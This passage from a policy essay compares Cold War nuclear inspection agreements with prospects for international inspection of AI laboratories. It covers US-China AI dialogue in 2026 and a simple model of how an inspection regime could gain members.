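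The two governments went further in 1988. Each invited the other's scientists to measure a nuclear explosion at its own test site, in Nevada in August and in Kazakhstan in September. The Americans put a cable into a hole near the bomb and calculated the explosion's power from how fast the shock wave crushed the cable from the bottom up. Two years later the governments agreed on detailed rules for verifying an unratified 1974 treaty that limited the size of underground tests.

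In July 1989 an American team on a Soviet cruiser in the Black Sea held a gamma-ray detector against the launch tube of a cruise missile and identified plutonium and enriched uranium inside. A Soviet team looked for neutrons from a helicopter, with the results described earlier. Visitors also inspected a laser facility at Sary Shagan in Kazakhstan that the Pentagon had said could destroy satellites. Von Hippel says the Pentagon was wrong, so the visit corrected an exaggerated fear.

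### Why the Soviet Union changed its mind

Gorbachev came to power in March 1985 and wanted to cut military spending, improve relations with the West and loosen censorship at home. After a reactor at Chernobyl exploded in April 1986, he could point to the harm that secrecy had done to Soviet citizens.

Economic strain made Gorbachev more willing to compromise. The Soviet Union spent a much larger share of its economy on the armed forces than the United States did, and the price of oil, one of its main exports, more than halved in 1986. But the Soviet economy was already doing badly when his predecessors walked out of the missile talks in 1983. Poor countries can also stay closed for decades, as North Korea has.

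Scientists gave Gorbachev practical ideas and people whom both sides trusted. But Soviet and Western scientists had been meeting at the Pugwash conferences on nuclear weapons since 1957, with much less effect on inspection. The 1975 Helsinki accords had also introduced 21 days' notice of exercises with more than 25,000 troops. These practices made the Stockholm accord easier to write, but they had existed for a decade without producing compulsory inspections.

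Of these explanations, the new leadership fits the timing best. The others probably determined how quickly Gorbachev could move once he had decided to, but one case is too few to separate the explanations with confidence. It also matters that he was not asked to open everything at once. Each visit was limited to a narrow question, and the INF Treaty removed American missiles that could reach Soviet territory from Europe within minutes.

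Other closed governments may have concluded from the Soviet Union's collapse in 1991 that openness threatens their rule. Gorbachev's wider policy of openness helped his opponents organise, although inspectors did not cause the collapse. Xi Jinping has repeatedly told Chinese officials to study the Soviet Communist Party's fall.

### American second thoughts

As Soviet objections weakened, American ones became more obvious. When Soviet seismologists wanted to visit matching sites around the Nevada test site in 1986, the Reagan administration would at first allow the visits only if Soviet officials also attended a demonstration of the American cable method. The US Navy, which refused to confirm or deny that any particular ship carried nuclear weapons, did not invite a Soviet team aboard in return after the Black Sea experiment.

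The United States retreated from "anytime, anywhere" inspections in the INF talks in August 1987, after Moscow had begun to accept intrusive checks. American intelligence agencies and defence companies did not want Soviet inspectors choosing which plants to enter.

In 1984, during negotiations on a chemical weapons ban, the United States proposed short-notice inspections that a host could not refuse. The Soviet foreign minister accepted the principle in August 1987. By 1991 the Americans and some of their allies wanted more protection for the host, and the Chemical Weapons Convention adopted managed access, which lets the host limit what inspectors see in order to protect unrelated secrets.

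A government could test its offer before negotiations began by carrying out the proposed inspection on its own territory, with its officials acting as the foreign inspectors. That would reveal most of the domestic objections.

### The United States and China

The United States and China have so far agreed to talk about AI. The dialogue goes back to a meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi in Beijing in May 2026 (South China Morning Post, 2026). In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed that each country warn the other about AI incidents (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026). The talks did not cover American limits on chip exports, the largest dispute between the two countries.

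After Xi's visit to Washington later that month, both governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two announcements, which are almost identical except that the American one calls the technology "super intelligence". Neither quoted text mentions inspection. According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said in November that he also expected the two governments to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

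There has been little visible progress since then. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that nobody has said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported that the next round of the dialogue would take place on 27 November. In December the status of both the dialogue and the channel was still unclear, according to Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*.

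Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed a human should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes this. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. This would be an awkward rule to start with because human control is hard to inspect.

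Neither the American nor the Chinese government appears to have publicly proposed letting foreign inspectors into its AI laboratories or data centres. Trump has said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Chinese regulators can already examine the training data and algorithms of companies that serve the public, but the rules give no independent evaluator continuing access to a laboratory, according to The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*.

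Suspicion of spying is as natural with AI as it was in 1955. Former American officials recommend US-China AI talks partly because they would give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). A senior Chinese security official has warned that AI in hostile hands could threaten the country's political and ideological security (The Korea Times, 2026, *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China*). A government with that fear would hesitate to let foreigners search its computers.

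The bargain is less one-sided than the Soviet one, however. Several leading Chinese companies publish their models' weights, while the leading American companies keep theirs secret. If both countries opened their laboratories, American companies might give away the more valuable methods, and the Chinese government would reveal more about its chips and military projects. A trade is possible because each side would learn something it wants to know.

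Neither the United States nor China has a leader who wants limits on AI badly enough to give up secrets to get them. Gorbachev saw the arms race as a burden on his economy, whereas both governments now expect AI to make their countries richer and stronger. Gao Wen, a member of China's national advisory committee on AI, told a forum in Hong Kong that "development is paramount". Bessent says American companies must keep their lead. The two countries also have no agreed limit on AI development for an inspector to check.

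Existing military contacts between China and the United States look more like the voluntary notice of exercises agreed at Helsinki in 1975 than the compulsory inspections agreed at Stockholm in 1986. Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) describes regular meetings on rules for encounters between ships and aircraft, and a separate working group on crisis communication. Europe took eleven years to move from voluntary notice to compulsory inspections, and AI may change too fast to allow that much time.

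As a small next step, the two sides could agree on what counts as an AI accident and which accidents they must report, as the Chinese engineer Gong Ke suggested at the Hong Kong forum. Engineers from both countries could also test monitoring equipment together at a data centre that does no secret work, much as the seismologists recorded chemical explosions before governments let anyone measure a nuclear one.

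### Starting with a few states

Universal inspection can begin in a single region. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 lets the member countries most active on the continent appoint observers, who can inspect any station at any time and photograph any area from the air. It also asks members to make their scientific results freely available. Twelve countries signed it, including the United States and the Soviet Union, and more than fifty now belong. The Soviet Union refused such inspection at home but accepted it in Antarctica because it had almost nothing to hide there.

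Argentina and Brazil, a more relevant example, both had secret uranium enrichment programmes under military rule. After civilian governments took over, Argentina's president showed his Brazilian counterpart around a formerly secret enrichment plant in 1987, and Brazil returned the invitation the following year. In 1991 they created a joint agency in which each country's inspectors visit the other's plants. They then accepted IAEA inspections of all their nuclear material and later joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Neither has accepted the Additional Protocol, which would give IAEA inspectors wider access.

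A simple model shows how membership might spread. Suppose a country that joins gains 1 point for each existing member, because it can now see what that member is doing, and 3 points from trade privileges. It joins if these gains at least equal the harm it expects from openness. If five open countries start the agreement, joining is worth 8 points, which is enough for ten countries that put the harm at 8. With 15 members, joining is worth 18 points, which is enough for another ten that put the harm at 18. With 25 members, it is worth 28 points, but a very secretive country that puts the harm at 40 stays out. Raising the trade privileges from 3 points to 15 would be just enough to bring it in.

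Real countries do not all count equally, and an agreement among 25 small democracies would do little to calm a race between the United States and China. Open publication also gives a rival less reason to join, because it can read everything inspectors find without opening anything itself, and it avoids the risks that members take on. To give outsiders a reason to join, members could share findings only with one another until their main rivals joined, but this would mean giving up part of the freedom to publish, at least for a while.

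In AI, countries are forming groups for other purposes. On 15 November 2026, the United States and nine partners signed a declaration on protecting AI technology from "hostile actors", according to *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact* (Tseng, 2026). Asia Times (2026) reports that China had announced AI partnerships with 28 countries in July. *China pushes back as US urges countries to pick sides* (2026) describes an American draft letter warning countries that joining China's framework would probably exclude them from the American one.

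Either group could adopt inspections among its own members, and that would be useful practice. But if countries can't belong to both groups, the agreement won't spread from one to the other, and inspection is most needed between them. Countries that belong to neither group, or have good relations with both, might make better founders of the agreement. They could open their own data centres first and invite American and Chinese engineers to watch how the inspections work.
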